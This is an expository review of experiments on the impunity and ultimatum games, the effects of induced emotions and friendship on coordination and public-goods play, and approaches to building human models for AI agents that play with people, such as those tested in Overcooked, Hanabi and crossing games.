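Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick introduced the impunity game in an experiment published in 1995. In each of ten rounds, ten proposers chose between splitting $4 equally and taking a larger share, which ranged from $2.20, leaving the responder $1.80, to $3.80, leaving 20 cents. Partners changed every round. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) recounts that in the last five rounds every proposer took the larger share and every responder accepted, even when the offer was 20 cents. Only 30 percent of games ended that way in the ultimatum version, and 46 percent did in a second ultimatum version that hid each player's choices from the experimenter. Being watched therefore seems to have mattered much less than being able to punish. But with only ten responders, the impunity result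 is compatible with as many as a quarter of people being willing to refuse.

Güth and Huck (1997), in *From Ultimatum Bargaining to Dictatorship*, had participants play four games that differed in what happened when a responder refused an offer. Proposers offered least when responders could turn down only their own share, and responders also tended to demand less in that game.

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues got a very different result in 2009. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that 30 to 40 percent of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer never learned of the rejection, so responders can't all have been trying to send a message. The researchers concluded that anger or moral disgust commits people to behaving a certain way regardless of the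 immediate consequences. Even in their data, rejections were only about half as common when they couldn't cost the proposer anything.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, suspected that some of these responders cared what the experimenters thought of them. In some of Yamagishi's sessions, an experimenter collected each responder's sealed envelope and later handed it back, so responders may have felt somebody knew their choice. Ma's team had 427 students in Hefei, China, each take an envelope containing the rules, an offer and the cash. Each student went into a cubicle, took the money or left it, sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. In some sessions an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. The envelopes also varied in whether they said the proposer would learn the decision.

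| Share who refused 2 yuan out of 10 | Proposer would find out | Proposer would not find out |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watching | 59% of 98 | 58% of 96 |
| Nobody watching | 53% of 78 | 31% of 83 |

Either audience was enough to raise refusals above half. Nearly a third of students still left the money in the envelope when nobody would know, and Ma and colleagues attribute this to negative emotions. But they inferred this by ruling out reputation, and didn't measure emotions. People can also refuse on principle, or because taking the money would lower their opinion of themselves. The students also marked how they would answer other offers, for no pay, and 26 percent of those in the fully private condition said they would refuse 9 yuan out of 10, which anger at a stingy proposer can't explain. The proposers were fictional, though the students were told otherwise, and the experiment had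 no ultimatum game for comparison.

### The Utrecht experiment

Real proposers tend to offer less when nobody can punish them, so responders in an impunity game may accept low offers partly because they expect them. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the offers themselves, but responders may then doubt that a real person made the offer. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, Vincent Buskens and colleagues report an experiment at Utrecht University that avoided both problems.

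They recruited 156 students, half as proposers and half as responders. Each student played 48 games with randomly changing, anonymous partners, in alternating blocks of 12 ultimatum games and 12 impunity games. The proposer could offer only a 50:50 or an 80:20 split. Only the responders knew which game they were playing, so proposers couldn't make lower offers in the impunity game, and responders had no reason to expect them. Proposers chose the unfair split a little over 40 percent of the time. Proposers learned only their total earnings at the end, not which offers had been rejected, so responders couldn't use a rejection to scold a proposer or to build a reputation for toughness.

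Responders rejected 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent in the impunity game. If the impunity figure measures how often people reject unfair offers regardless of the effect on the proposer, such rejections make up about a fifth of all rejections of unfair offers in the ultimatum game. The same calculation with Yamagishi's figures gives about half.

After the last game, responders rated how each kind of offer had made them feel. They reported more anger and envy, and less happiness, about unfair offers in the impunity game, even though they rejected much less in that game. Their anger was mild, at 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, between "a little" and "moderately".

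Four responders in each session also wore electrodes that recorded the activity of the brain and of the muscles used in frowning and smiling. Unfair offers produced slightly more frowning, mainly in the impunity game among people whom a separate test classed as prosocial, meaning that they cared about other people's payoffs. In the ultimatum game, frowning did not predict who would reject. Prosocial people rejected 46 percent of unfair ultimatum offers, compared with 27 percent for people who were more selfish. Prosocial responders whose resting brain activity suggested a tendency to anger were no more likely to reject than other prosocial responders.

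The difference in rejection rates is strong evidence, because the experimenters controlled which game people played and the offers were alike in both. The evidence about feelings is weaker. The frowning analysis covers only the ultimatum game, because only 8 of the responders wearing electrodes rejected any offers in the impunity game, 24 in total. Responders rated their anger from memory after deciding, and may have adjusted the ratings to fit their decisions. There is also one exception to the general pattern: among the more selfish responders, those who reported more anger were more likely to reject ultimatum offers. Buskens and colleagues suspect, though, that rejecting may have led them to report anger, rather than the reverse.

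Playing both games in turn may also have made the difference between them unusually clear. One brain response, a dip in voltage about a quarter of a second after an offer appears, was stronger for unfair offers than for fair ones in the ultimatum game but not in the impunity game. The researchers suggest that responders in the impunity game had decided to accept everything before they saw the offer. That would leave them little chance to act on a flash of anger, so someone who faces a single unexpected insult might behave differently.

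### Why the results differ

The studies used different wording. Bolton and Zwick asked players to choose between boxes listing payments, without using the words "accept" or "reject". Yamagishi's team thought this explained why nobody refused. But the Utrecht experiment used those words and still found few rejections, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

Invented offers don't explain the difference either, because studies that used them found both high and low rejection rates. In *Gender Identification and Stake Size Effects in the Impunity Game*, an online experiment in Spain, Doñate-Buendía, Bejarano and García-Gallego (2023) asked 596 people to imagine that a man or a woman had offered them a fifth of €5 or €10, and 12 percent refused. Participants were paid through a prize draw, so their answers didn't affect their earnings. When those in the €10 group then answered for every possible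 split, more refused €3 (25 percent) than €2 (11 percent), which suggests that many weren't thinking hard about the later questions. Ma's students, whose proposers were also fictional, refused much more often, and they gave up real cash. Responders who doubt that a proposer exists might treat the ultimatum and impunity games alike, but that doesn't explain why they would turn down money in either.

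Expectations may matter more. By the last rounds of Bolton and Zwick's impunity game, responders saw only unequal offers. If people judge an offer by what they expected, as the experiments by Vavra and colleagues suggest, these responders had little to be upset about. Each student in Hefei opened only one envelope and had no earlier offers to compare it with. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yamagishi's team found similar rejection rates in a version where people answered a series of offers.

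The size of the offer also matters. In Kritikos and Tan's *Influence in the Face of Impunity* (2016), real proposers at a German university divided about €10 in cash, and each pair played once. When proposers would learn the responder's decision, 6 of the 7 responders who were offered something, but no more than a tenth of the money, refused it. Everyone offered more accepted. Refusing cost the six at most €1 and let them show the proposer what they thought of the offer. Kritikos and Tan compare this to a petrol station attendant who throws a 10-cent tip into the bin in front of the driver.

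Proposers seem to mind such gestures. When they would not learn the responder's decision, 44 percent offered nothing, compared with 26 percent when they would. A refusal can therefore hurt the proposer a little even when it costs them no money, so an impunity game in which the proposer finds out does not cleanly test whether people refuse when this has no effect on the other player. Private versions, such as the Utrecht experiment, are better tests.

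Culture or location may also matter. Refusals were common in Japan and China and rare in the Netherlands and Spain, but these experiments differed in so many other ways that we cannot tell how much of the gap is due to the country.

Balafoutas and Jaber-Lopez (2018), in *Impunity under pressure*, found that people reject unfair offers in the impunity game more often when they have to decide quickly. They take this as support for the idea that emotion acts as a commitment device, since hurried people have less time to overrule a feeling. But hurried people also have less time to notice that the proposer keeps the money anyway, so they may be treating the game as an ordinary ultimatum game.

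### Which kind of anger the evidence counts against

When rejecting could not hurt the proposer, rejections fell by half in Yamagishi's experiments and by four fifths in Utrecht. If anger overrode self-interest and made people reject whatever the consequences, rejections should have been about equally common in both games. Some people may still reject offers this way, but they can't account for most ultimatum rejections.

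The results are still consistent with the frustration model because, like inequity aversion, it predicts that even an angry responder will accept in the impunity game. The difference between the two games therefore can't be used to distinguish these explanations. The Utrecht researchers conclude that responders do not reject out of anger, but their main result doesn't justify that conclusion.

The frustration model can explain why people were angrier in the impunity game. Suppose 40 percent of proposers offer 2 out of 10 and the rest offer 5. Responders who plan to accept everything expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8, so their frustration at an offer of 2 is 1.8. Responders who plan to refuse the 2 expect only 3, so their frustration is 1. People who refuse low offers in the ultimatum game but take them in the impunity game should therefore be more frustrated in the impunity game. Buskens and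 colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that people resent being unable to punish, and their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Frowning did not predict rejection, which counts against the frustration model, since more frustrated responders should reject more often. But frowning is a crude measure of mild anger, and the sample was a few dozen people. Among prosocial responders, the brain response to unfair offers predicted rejection, but in opposite directions at two neighbouring electrodes. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards the left side of the head. They treat the brain response as a sign of social preferences because it reflects a mismatch between the offer and what the person expected. The frustration formula starts from the same mismatch, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

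The evidence also counts against only part of the idea that a hot temper benefits people who have it. That part is the claim that the temper is so automatic that people can't switch it off in a private impunity game, and the evidence counts against it at least for most of the Utrecht students. A temper has to show only where it can win better offers, which it can't do in that game.

None of the payoff formulas explains why some people refuse in private. Mistakes could produce a rate of 6.5 percent, but probably not Ma's 31 percent. In *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) tested whether moral conviction could explain these refusals. Their first study, run online with 1,542 Americans, asked responders for the smallest offer they would accept out of 10 cents. The average was 3.96 cents in the ultimatum game and 3.08 in a private impunity game,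 where 32 percent of responders still demanded exactly half. Responders answered before they received any offer that could have made them angry.

In a second study, with about 1,000 people and 10 pence at stake, the researchers told some participants to "please decide according to what you think is morally right". With this instruction, the average demand rose from 3.39 to 4.23 pence in the impunity game but hardly changed in the ultimatum game. Some people may therefore refuse privately because they believe they shouldn't take part in an unfair deal. But the instruction could also have led people to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and holding to a principle cost them only a few pence.

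## Do emotions affect play in coordination games?

Players in a stag hunt make no offers, so they have no stingy proposer to be angry with. The frustration formula doesn't produce anger either, because both players choose before anything could have disappointed them. They can still bring emotions from outside the game or from earlier rounds, but those emotions would have to affect play through something other than a wish to punish.

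Thomas Schelling described a homeowner and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. In one equilibrium, which both prefer, nobody shoots and the burglar leaves quietly. In the other, each shoots because he expects to be shot at. Schelling pointed out that nervousness could be enough to make them shoot, without any calculation.

Fear might make a player more pessimistic about the other person. In the earlier stag hunt, hunting stag requires 75 percent confidence that the partner will do the same. A player who is 80 percent sure should hunt stag, but should switch to hare if fear lowers that confidence to 70 percent. Fear might also make a player less willing to take a risk without changing that belief. Someone who values money by its square root needs to be 87 percent sure, so 80 percent is no longer enough.

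Anger might instead reduce how far people reason. In the level-k model of the stag hunt, players who don't reason at all choose at random and everyone else hunts hare. Anger that stopped people from reasoning would therefore lead more of them to hunt stag by chance.

### Frightened players

*An Experimental Test of the Effects of Fear in a Coordination Game* (Aldama, Sambrano and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of fear on beliefs and on risk-taking separately. Two players each choose whether to join a protest against a regime, which falls only if both join. Staying out pays −*c*. Joining costs θ and brings a gain of *R* if the other player also joins. When θ lies between *c* and *R* + *c*, this is a stag hunt. But each player sees only a rough private estimate of θ, so there is a single equilibrium, in which a player joins if their estimate is below 1. When the estimate is exactly 1,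 the other player is as likely to join as not, and joining pays the same on average as staying out.

If fear affects players in either way, they should join only at lower estimates. In the researchers' illustration of increased risk aversion, the limit for joining falls from 1 to 0.98 when the stakes are low and to 0.72 when they are high.

The experiment had 432 participants in 32 sessions at two American universities. In some sessions, participants watched seven minutes of a horror film and heard sudden loud noises during three rounds of the game. In the others, they watched a film about the solar system. Everyone then played 15 rounds with changing partners, without learning any results until the end. In five rounds the partner was a computer that always played the equilibrium strategy, which removed doubt about how another person would play. In another five, players knew θ exactly.

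Fear had no detectable effect on how often people joined in any of the three versions. Participants joined less often when their estimate of the cost was higher, so they were paying attention. They reported about half a point more fear on a four-point scale after the horror film, though a stress-related enzyme in their saliva did not rise significantly. In the rounds where θ was known, frightened players became slightly more willing to join as the stakes rose, but this effect was only marginally significant.

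The researchers showed everyone in a session the same film, so they were in effect comparing 32 groups and could have missed a modest effect. They suspect that fear matters more when it comes from the decision itself, as when someone deciding whether to protest fears arrest, than when it comes from a horror film.

The effects of fear and anger on risk-taking may depend on whether the risk comes from chance or from another person. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, had people write about something that made them afraid or angry. Frightened people took fewer risks than angry people in lotteries, but more in a stag hunt, where the risk was the other player's choice. The study had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether fear made people more willing to rely on a partner or anger made them less willing.

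Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear*, included a neutral group but no coordination game. They recruited 175 people in Germany. Some expected a mock job interview in front of two people in lab coats, some received unfair criticism of an essay they had written, and the rest expected only to read a text aloud. While waiting, participants played several games, including trust, public-goods, dictator and ultimatum games. The researchers combined 12 measures of behaviour into one score for cooperation and another for punishment.

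Frightened people scored 0.45 higher than angry people on a standardised scale of cooperation, but neither group differed significantly from the neutral one. The gap came entirely from people whom a later test classed as selfish, only 16 in the fear group and 17 in the anger group. The researchers suggest that selfish people cooperate when afraid because they want protection. Anger didn't raise punishment scores, which included rejections in the ultimatum and impunity games.

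### Knowing how the other player feels

A player's mood can also affect a game by changing what the other player expects. In a stag hunt with 98 business students, researchers told one member of each pair whether the other had just written about something frightening, something happy or an ordinary class. Of the informed players, 69 percent of those with a neutral partner chose the risky option, compared with 31 percent of those with a frightened partner. On average, they estimated a 50 percent chance that a neutral partner would take the risk and a 36 percent chance that a frightened partner would.

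Frightened players took the risk more often than neutral players (88 percent against 63 percent), although their partners had expected the opposite. The difference was not statistically significant. Pairs with a frightened member earned an average of $18.13 between them, while neutral pairs earned $26.88. Each condition had only 16 or 17 pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the pairs with a frightened member seem to have lost more money because of the mistaken belief about fear than because of fear itself.

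The same belief can help players when they do better by choosing differently from one another. In a market-entry game, a firm profits from entering only if few others do, so a player should enter when the others are likely to stay out. In *The strategic value of emotions*, Vogt and Schade used film clips to induce happiness and fear in 168 entrepreneurs and students, who played in groups of three. People entered most often against two anxious opponents and least often against two happy ones (p < 0.001). Women also reacted more than men to their own induced feelings.

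Vogt and Schade conclude that people use each other's emotions to coordinate. This can work even if players are wrong about how anxious people behave, as long as the anxious players also expect the others to enter and therefore stay out. Players can then use their opponents' mood as a focal point for deciding who should enter, even though it changes no one's payoff. In the stag hunt, by contrast, both players have to be bold to reach the better outcome, so a partner's reputation for being frightened can only make that outcome less likely.

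### Friends and strangers

Friendship also changes what people expect of each other. Chierchia, Tufano and Coricelli (2020), in *The Differential Impact of Friendship on Cooperative and Competitive Coordination*, asked 78 participants in Los Angeles to bring a friend, but not a romantic partner, to the laboratory. Each played 20 stag hunts and 20 entry games with the friend, and the same 40 games with strangers. In each game, a player could take a safe payment, which ranged from nothing to $15, or try for $15. In the stag hunt, the risky choice paid only if the other player made it too, and in the entry game, it paid only if the other player did not. Participants learned no results until the end.

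With friends, people took the risk more often in the stag hunt and less often in the entry game. The table gives two examples calculated from the researchers' fitted model.

| Game | Safe payment | Takes the risk with a stranger | Takes the risk with a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | $11 | 47% | 81% |
| Entry game | $3 | 67% | 55% |

When the safe choice in the stag hunt pays $11, a player needs to be 73 percent sure that the other will choose stag before doing the same, close to the 75 percent in the earlier example. The increase from 47 to 81 percent is large compared with any effect of a film clip. Friends also matched their choices more often in the stag hunt and earned more, but most of this advantage disappeared in the entry game.

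Chierchia and colleagues think friends care about each other's earnings and expect the same in return. In the stag hunt, both motives favor the same choice. In the entry game, a considerate player leaves the $15 to the friend, but if the friend does the same, nobody gets it.

The effect of friendship remained after the researchers controlled for each person's willingness to bet on a lottery, so general boldness doesn't fully explain it. People who rated their friendship more highly also took more risks with that friend in the stag hunt (a correlation of 0.37). But besides feeling affection, friends know each other's habits, will meet again, and can ask each other afterwards what they chose. How often the friends had been meeting, a rough stand-in for future contact, explained little of the effect. The experiment still can't separate affection from well-founded confidence in what a friend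 will choose.

### Anger and reasoning

The beauty-contest game, in which players try to guess a fraction of the average of the numbers chosen, is useful for testing whether anger affects reasoning because fairness has little bearing on it. In *Anger impairs strategic behavior*, Castagnetti, Proto and Sofianos (2023) had 351 students at the University of Warwick play it in groups of three for ten rounds. The player closest to 70 percent of the group's average won £10, though only one round counted for payment.

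Before playing, some students spent ten minutes writing about events that had made them angry. In a second experiment, others wrote about events that had made them sad. The control groups wrote about their day and their usual evenings. The researchers told everyone that people had received different questions, so that angry students would not assume they were playing against other angry students.

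They measured how far each guess was from the number that would have hit the target exactly, given the other two guesses. If the others chose 50 and 40, that number is about 27. A guess can be far from it and still win (10 would beat 40 in this example), so earnings are a useful second measure. The table adds average guesses, earnings and estimated reasoning levels from an earlier version of the study, *Anger and Strategic Behavior* (Castagnetti and Proto, 2020).

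| | Angry | Control | Sad | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the ideal guess, first round | 27.5 | 22.3 | 27.0 | 24.5 |
| Average guess, all rounds | 24.9 | 22.4 | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| Average winnings per round | £2.96 | £3.72 | £3.13 | £3.56 |
| Estimated share of guesses made at random | 34% | 25% | 22% | 30% |

Angry students guessed further from the equilibrium of 0 and further from the ideal guess. After adjusting for previous play and differences between groups, the researchers estimated that anger increased the distance from the ideal guess by 1.9 points over the ten rounds. They found no significant effect of sadness on guesses or on their distance from the ideal.

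Anger and sadness differed less clearly in their effects on winnings. With the same kind of adjustment, anger lowered winnings by £0.66 a round, which was statistically significant, and sadness lowered them by £0.53, which was not. These estimates are too close and too uncertain to show that anger reduced winnings more than sadness did. Every group shared £10 in every round, so whatever an angry student lost went to someone else in the group. The share of random guesses differed by five percentage points between the two control groups, which had done the same writing exercise, so a nine-point increase from anger is not very large.

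*Do emotions affect strategic sophistication?* (Gonzo, 2023) found a similar effect on guesses among 143 students in Argentina. The target was half the average, and the prize was extra exam points. Students who had written about things that made them angry guessed 6 to 8 points higher than those who had written about things that relaxed them, whose average guess was about 18. Relaxation may have helped the comparison group, so some of the gap may not be due to anger.

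If anger does make more people choose at random, it could matter a good deal in large groups playing the minimum-effort game, where one low choice hurts everybody. Suppose 25 percent of players choose a number from 1 to 7 at random and nobody else chooses 1. In a group of 15, the chance that at least one person chooses 1 is then 42 percent. If anger raises the share choosing at random to 34 percent, the chance rises to 53 percent. A 9-point increase in random choice thus raises the group's risk by 11 points, though the risk is already high in the calmer group.

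### Moods in public-goods games

Public-goods games, in which people pay into a common pot that benefits the whole group, are not coordination games. In the experiments below, each token paid in returned half a token to every member, including the payer. Someone who cares only about money should therefore pay in nothing, whatever the others do. People usually pay in something, so a feeling that makes them less generous moves them towards the equilibrium of paying nothing.

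Anger seems to make people contribute less in public goods games and punish more. In *The Effects of Induced Emotions on Pro-Social Behaviour*, Drouvelis and Grosskopf (2015) showed 330 students in Birmingham either a comic scene with Mr Bean or a scene in which a bully harasses a boy at school. The students then played once in groups of three, with 20 tokens each. Angry students contributed 4.9 tokens on average and happy ones 6.2. When the students knew they could punish each other afterwards, the averages were 7.4 and 9.8. Angry students also tended to punish more for a given shortfall in someone's contribution. Because punishing costs the punisher money, the subgame-perfect prediction is that nobody punishes and nobody contributes. Angry students were therefore closer to equilibrium than happy ones when contributing, but further from it when punishing.

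Since every participant was either angry or happy, happiness might explain the difference between the groups. Drouvelis and Grosskopf found that their happy students contributed about as much as British students in an earlier experiment without films, which suggests that anger was responsible, though this compares separate experiments.

In *Incidental Emotions and Cooperation in a Public Goods Game*, Nguyen and Noussair (2022) included a neutral condition and found, more puzzlingly, that frightened, happy and disgusted students all contributed less on average than neutral ones. They had 141 students in Arizona wear virtual-reality headsets and walk a tightrope over a canyon (fear), go surfing (happiness), see disgusting things in food (disgust) or look at a field of flowers (neutral). Over ten rounds, the neutral group contributed an average of 12.7 of their 20 tokens, compared with 9.7 for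 the frightened group, 10.0 for the happy group and 10.3 for the disgusted group. The four groups began at similar levels, and the differences were significant only by the last round.

Happiness lowered contributions about as much as fear did, which the researchers hadn't expected. The flower group may be the unusual one, because contributions normally fall as people repeat this game but did not fall significantly in that group. Nguyen and Noussair speculate that the flowers suppressed feelings the game itself would have caused, such as irritation with people who contribute little. They present the study as exploratory because the sample was small and they didn't correct for testing many differences.

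### How much emotion explains

Induced moods affect choices much less than payoffs do. Players in the experiments by Goeree and Holt and by Dal Bó and colleagues made very different choices when the payoffs changed, but watching a horror film had no detectable effect on a similar choice in Aldama's experiment.

A mood that people bring into the laboratory also can't explain why the same players in van Huyck's experiment chose high effort when it was free and low effort when they had to pay for it. Strategic uncertainty alone explains both choices. The largest effects in this literature, those of a frightened partner and of a friend, seem to work mainly by changing that uncertainty. On this evidence, induced emotion accounts for very little of the coordination failure, though only a handful of experiments have tested its effect.

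Feelings that the game itself provokes may matter more. Castagnetti and colleagues cite experiments by Ho and others on repeated beauty contests, in which players who had lost earlier rounds vented their annoyance by choosing the most obviously wrong number. In the Indian stag hunt, high-caste men were slower to try stag again after hunting it alone, perhaps because they were angry with their partners or because they had stopped trusting them. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change how people feel about a failed round without changing what they learn from it.

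## How should an AI system model human players?

A system that plays with people needs a human model, a component that predicts or explains what a person will do. The simplest human model assumes that the other player always finds the best move, or plays the way the system itself does. An AI proposer with this model would offer a responder 1 unit out of 10 and usually end up with nothing. In the earlier stag hunt, where stag pays 4 if both players choose it and hare always pays 3, the system would predict that its partner will choose the better equilibrium, so it would hunt stag too. But in the experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, 60 percent of players chose stag in the first round. Hunting stag with them earns 2.4 on average, less than the 3 from hunting hare.

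### Partners who make mistakes

Some of the best-known game-playing systems, such as those for Go, learned mainly through self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this works better in competition than in cooperation. In a competitive game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a system that prepares for its opponent's best move can only benefit from a mistake. In the paper's example, the system picks a branch that should earn it 3 and gets 7 when the person errs. In a cooperative game, where both players receive the same payoff, the system aims for the outcome worth 8, but the person errs and both get 1.

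Carroll and colleagues tested how well AI agents cooperate with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. Others trained with a human model, a neural network that had learned to imitate people from half of the roughly 16 games recorded in each kitchen. Sixty people recruited online then each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the best of the others in the remaining two.

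The self-trained agents had developed rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for its soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they went round in only one direction, repeatedly bumping into people until the people gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which may be why the human model made less difference with real partners than with simulated ones.

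A human model that is slightly wrong can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner, a program that searches ahead for the best sequence of moves. It did well with an exact model of its simulated partner, but with a model of the same kind built from different recordings, it got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse. They also considered another explanation for their main result. The imitation network plays erratically, so training with it might prepare an agent for odd situations, whether or not the network resembles a person. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

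Later work suggests that varied training partners do help. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that agents exposed to a range of imperfect simulated partners coordinated better with 40 human players in *Overcooked*. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, instead base the variety on known human limits. In their game, one player fires a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. The simulated partners take 140 to 190 milliseconds to react, need a short recovery time between actions, and miss changes in speed or tilt too small for a person to notice. Agents trained with 45 such partners did as well with new simulated partners as agents trained by the strongest alternative method. Simmons and colleagues have designed a study with people but have not yet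 run it.

Human players may have different goals from those an AI system expects, as well as play imperfectly. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* player who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent whose training partners had differed in skill, but not in what they were trying to make, added onions anyway and made the soup worthless.

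### Partners with different habits

Sometimes both partners play well and still fail to coordinate. When Crawford and colleagues paid pairs the same prize for matching on X or on Y, 76 percent of people chose X. Because the payoffs are equal, an agent trained by self-play could just as easily learn to choose Y. It would then match copies of itself every time but people only 24 percent of the time.

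The card game Hanabi has many conventions. Players cooperate to build a stack of cards in each colour, in numerical order. Each player can see their partner's cards but not their own, and learns about their own hand only from hints that name a colour or a number. Experienced players read more into a hint than its literal meaning, for example that the card it points to is safe to play. Carroll and colleagues describe agents that trained together and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no person would understand at once.

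Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much players gain from inferring more than hints literally say. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. For example, if a card must be red or blue and between 2 and 5, and three of the eight unseen cards that fit this description are playable, the card has a 5 in 8 chance of failing. If players' cards fail less often than this calculation predicts, the players must have learned something more from their partners' choices, provided the deck was fairly shuffled and they used only what they had seen in the game.

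In games between people, cards failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal hints implied. When people played with AI partners, the gap was 16 points and varied by partner. Two of the three AI agents chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do next. Going by the literal hints, the cards people played had a similar chance of failing with all three agents, 38 to 41 percent. But 34 percent failed with the agent that did not reason this way, compared with 14 percent for the better of the other two. These games come from a 2017 dataset in which two enthusiasts supplied over half the human plays, though the difference between partners also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people with different partners.

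Conventions also govern who goes first. Yang, Liu and colleagues recorded 3,456 encounters in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a car at a crossing (*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, 2026). The first to cross earned a bonus, players lost points for changing speed, and a collision carried a heavy penalty for both. As in the market-entry game, the players did best by choosing differently, with one going and the other yielding.

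Yang and colleagues then put five language models in the place of one player. Three had a higher risk of collision than people did but didn't get through first more often. A fourth got through first more often but also took more risk, and the fifth was safer but too timid. Asking the models to work out the other player's intentions didn't solve the problem, and asking them to avoid risk made them overcautious.

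The researchers compared smooth crossings with bad ones and found three regularities. The outcome becomes clear early, one player claims priority while the other yields, and the player with the advantage in position or speed usually goes first. Adding these regularities to the instructions improved all five models. Those tests used recordings, which cannot react, so the researchers also trained smaller, faster models to follow the same principles and had them play live with people. These models scored nearly four times as much as the baseline strategy and 43 percent more than pairs of people. An advantage in position seems to work like a focal point, because both players can see it and expect the other to act on it.

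### Ways to build a human model

An agent for *Overcooked* needs to model people in only one kitchen at a time, but a system that deals with people more widely needs a model that also works in games where it has not seen them play.

| Human model | What it uses to make a prediction | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural formula | Payoffs and a few numbers describing the player | Anything the formula leaves out |
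| Neural network trained on choices in games | Payoffs | Labels, moods, delays and who the partner is |
| Language model fine-tuned on human choices | A written account of the experiment and the person's earlier choices | Changes in the instructions |
| Language model given a list of traits | A written account of the game and a score for each trait | The reasons behind the choice |
| Planner that stays close to human play | A model of how people play that game, and the payoffs | Games with few records of human play |

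Formulas need little data, and we can see why they make a given prediction. In work by Zhu and colleagues, a simple formula closed 82 percent of the gap in accuracy between random guessing and a neural network. But a formula can only describe the motives that someone put into it. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than equal gains, to represent the human side in simulated contests with AI agents. No people took part, so the results show what the theory implies, and real players may behave differently.

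Networks trained on choices can find patterns that nobody wrote into a formula. Zhu and colleagues reached 96 percent by using a network to set the noise in each game, and 97 percent by using it to set the number of reasoning steps too. But their networks use only a game's payoffs, so they must make the same prediction for two stag hunts with identical payoffs, even if one is played with a stranger and the other with a friend. In an experiment by Chierchia and colleagues, playing with a friend instead of a stranger raised the share of risky choices from 47 to 81 percent.

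Researchers can also have an AI system search for readable formulas that predict how people play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, a program that repeatedly rewrites short pieces of code and keeps those that are simple and predict well. The data came from 411 people who had played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents with exploitable patterns of play. The programs AlphaEvolve found fitted the data better than the standard models did. The program that described the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed record of the opponent's behaviour than the one that described people, and the strongest language models also won more often than people did. A system that used itself as its model of people would therefore overestimate how much they notice.

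Centaur is an attempt at a general model of human choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) took Llama 3.1, an open language model, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. For people who were not in its training data, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice the person made, compared with 57 percent for specialised psychological models and 56 percent for Llama without the extra training. It also predicted choices in new kinds of experiment, including economic games.

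Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last answer. They removed the instructions from four of the experiments it had predicted best, leaving only the record of what happened, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. It also beat them when the instructions told it to choose the letter J every time. When only the sequence of a person's choices was left, it still did better on two. Centaur did predict better with the original instructions, so the instructions had some effect.

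Such patterns don't help with a person who decides once, and they don't show what happens when the rules change. The impunity game differs from the ultimatum game by little more than a sentence in the instructions, yet in Utrecht that difference cut refusals of unfair offers from 33 to 6.5 percent. A model that doesn't use the instructions properly would not predict this drop.

Predicting a person's next choice from their real earlier ones is easier than simulating the person from the start, when each simulated choice affects the next. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur simulated people poorly and, on a card-sorting task outside its training data, also predicted their choices less well than a specialised model. Binz and colleagues had reported realistic simulations in three experiments, so Centaur's success seems to depend on the task.

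Type vectors, which score a person on a set of traits, are a much simpler way to describe that person to a language model. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave a model a profile such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and asked it to play. They searched for the profiles whose play came closest to 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten roles from classic economic games. Risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust were enough for a close match, and with five levels each they allow only 125 types. Among the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, the best profiles fell into fewer than a dozen clusters. A person's profile from some games also predicted their choices in a game the researchers had held back.

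Fairness and altruism were among the five traits tested, but neither was needed for the close match. The language model may already reflect ordinary ideas about fairness, so this doesn't show that people are indifferent to it. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit does not establish what motivates people.

The last approach builds human habits into the choice of moves. It suits games such as Diplomacy, where seven players make and break alliances, and a strategy that works among copies of a program may make no sense to people. One version chooses each move *a* with a probability proportional to

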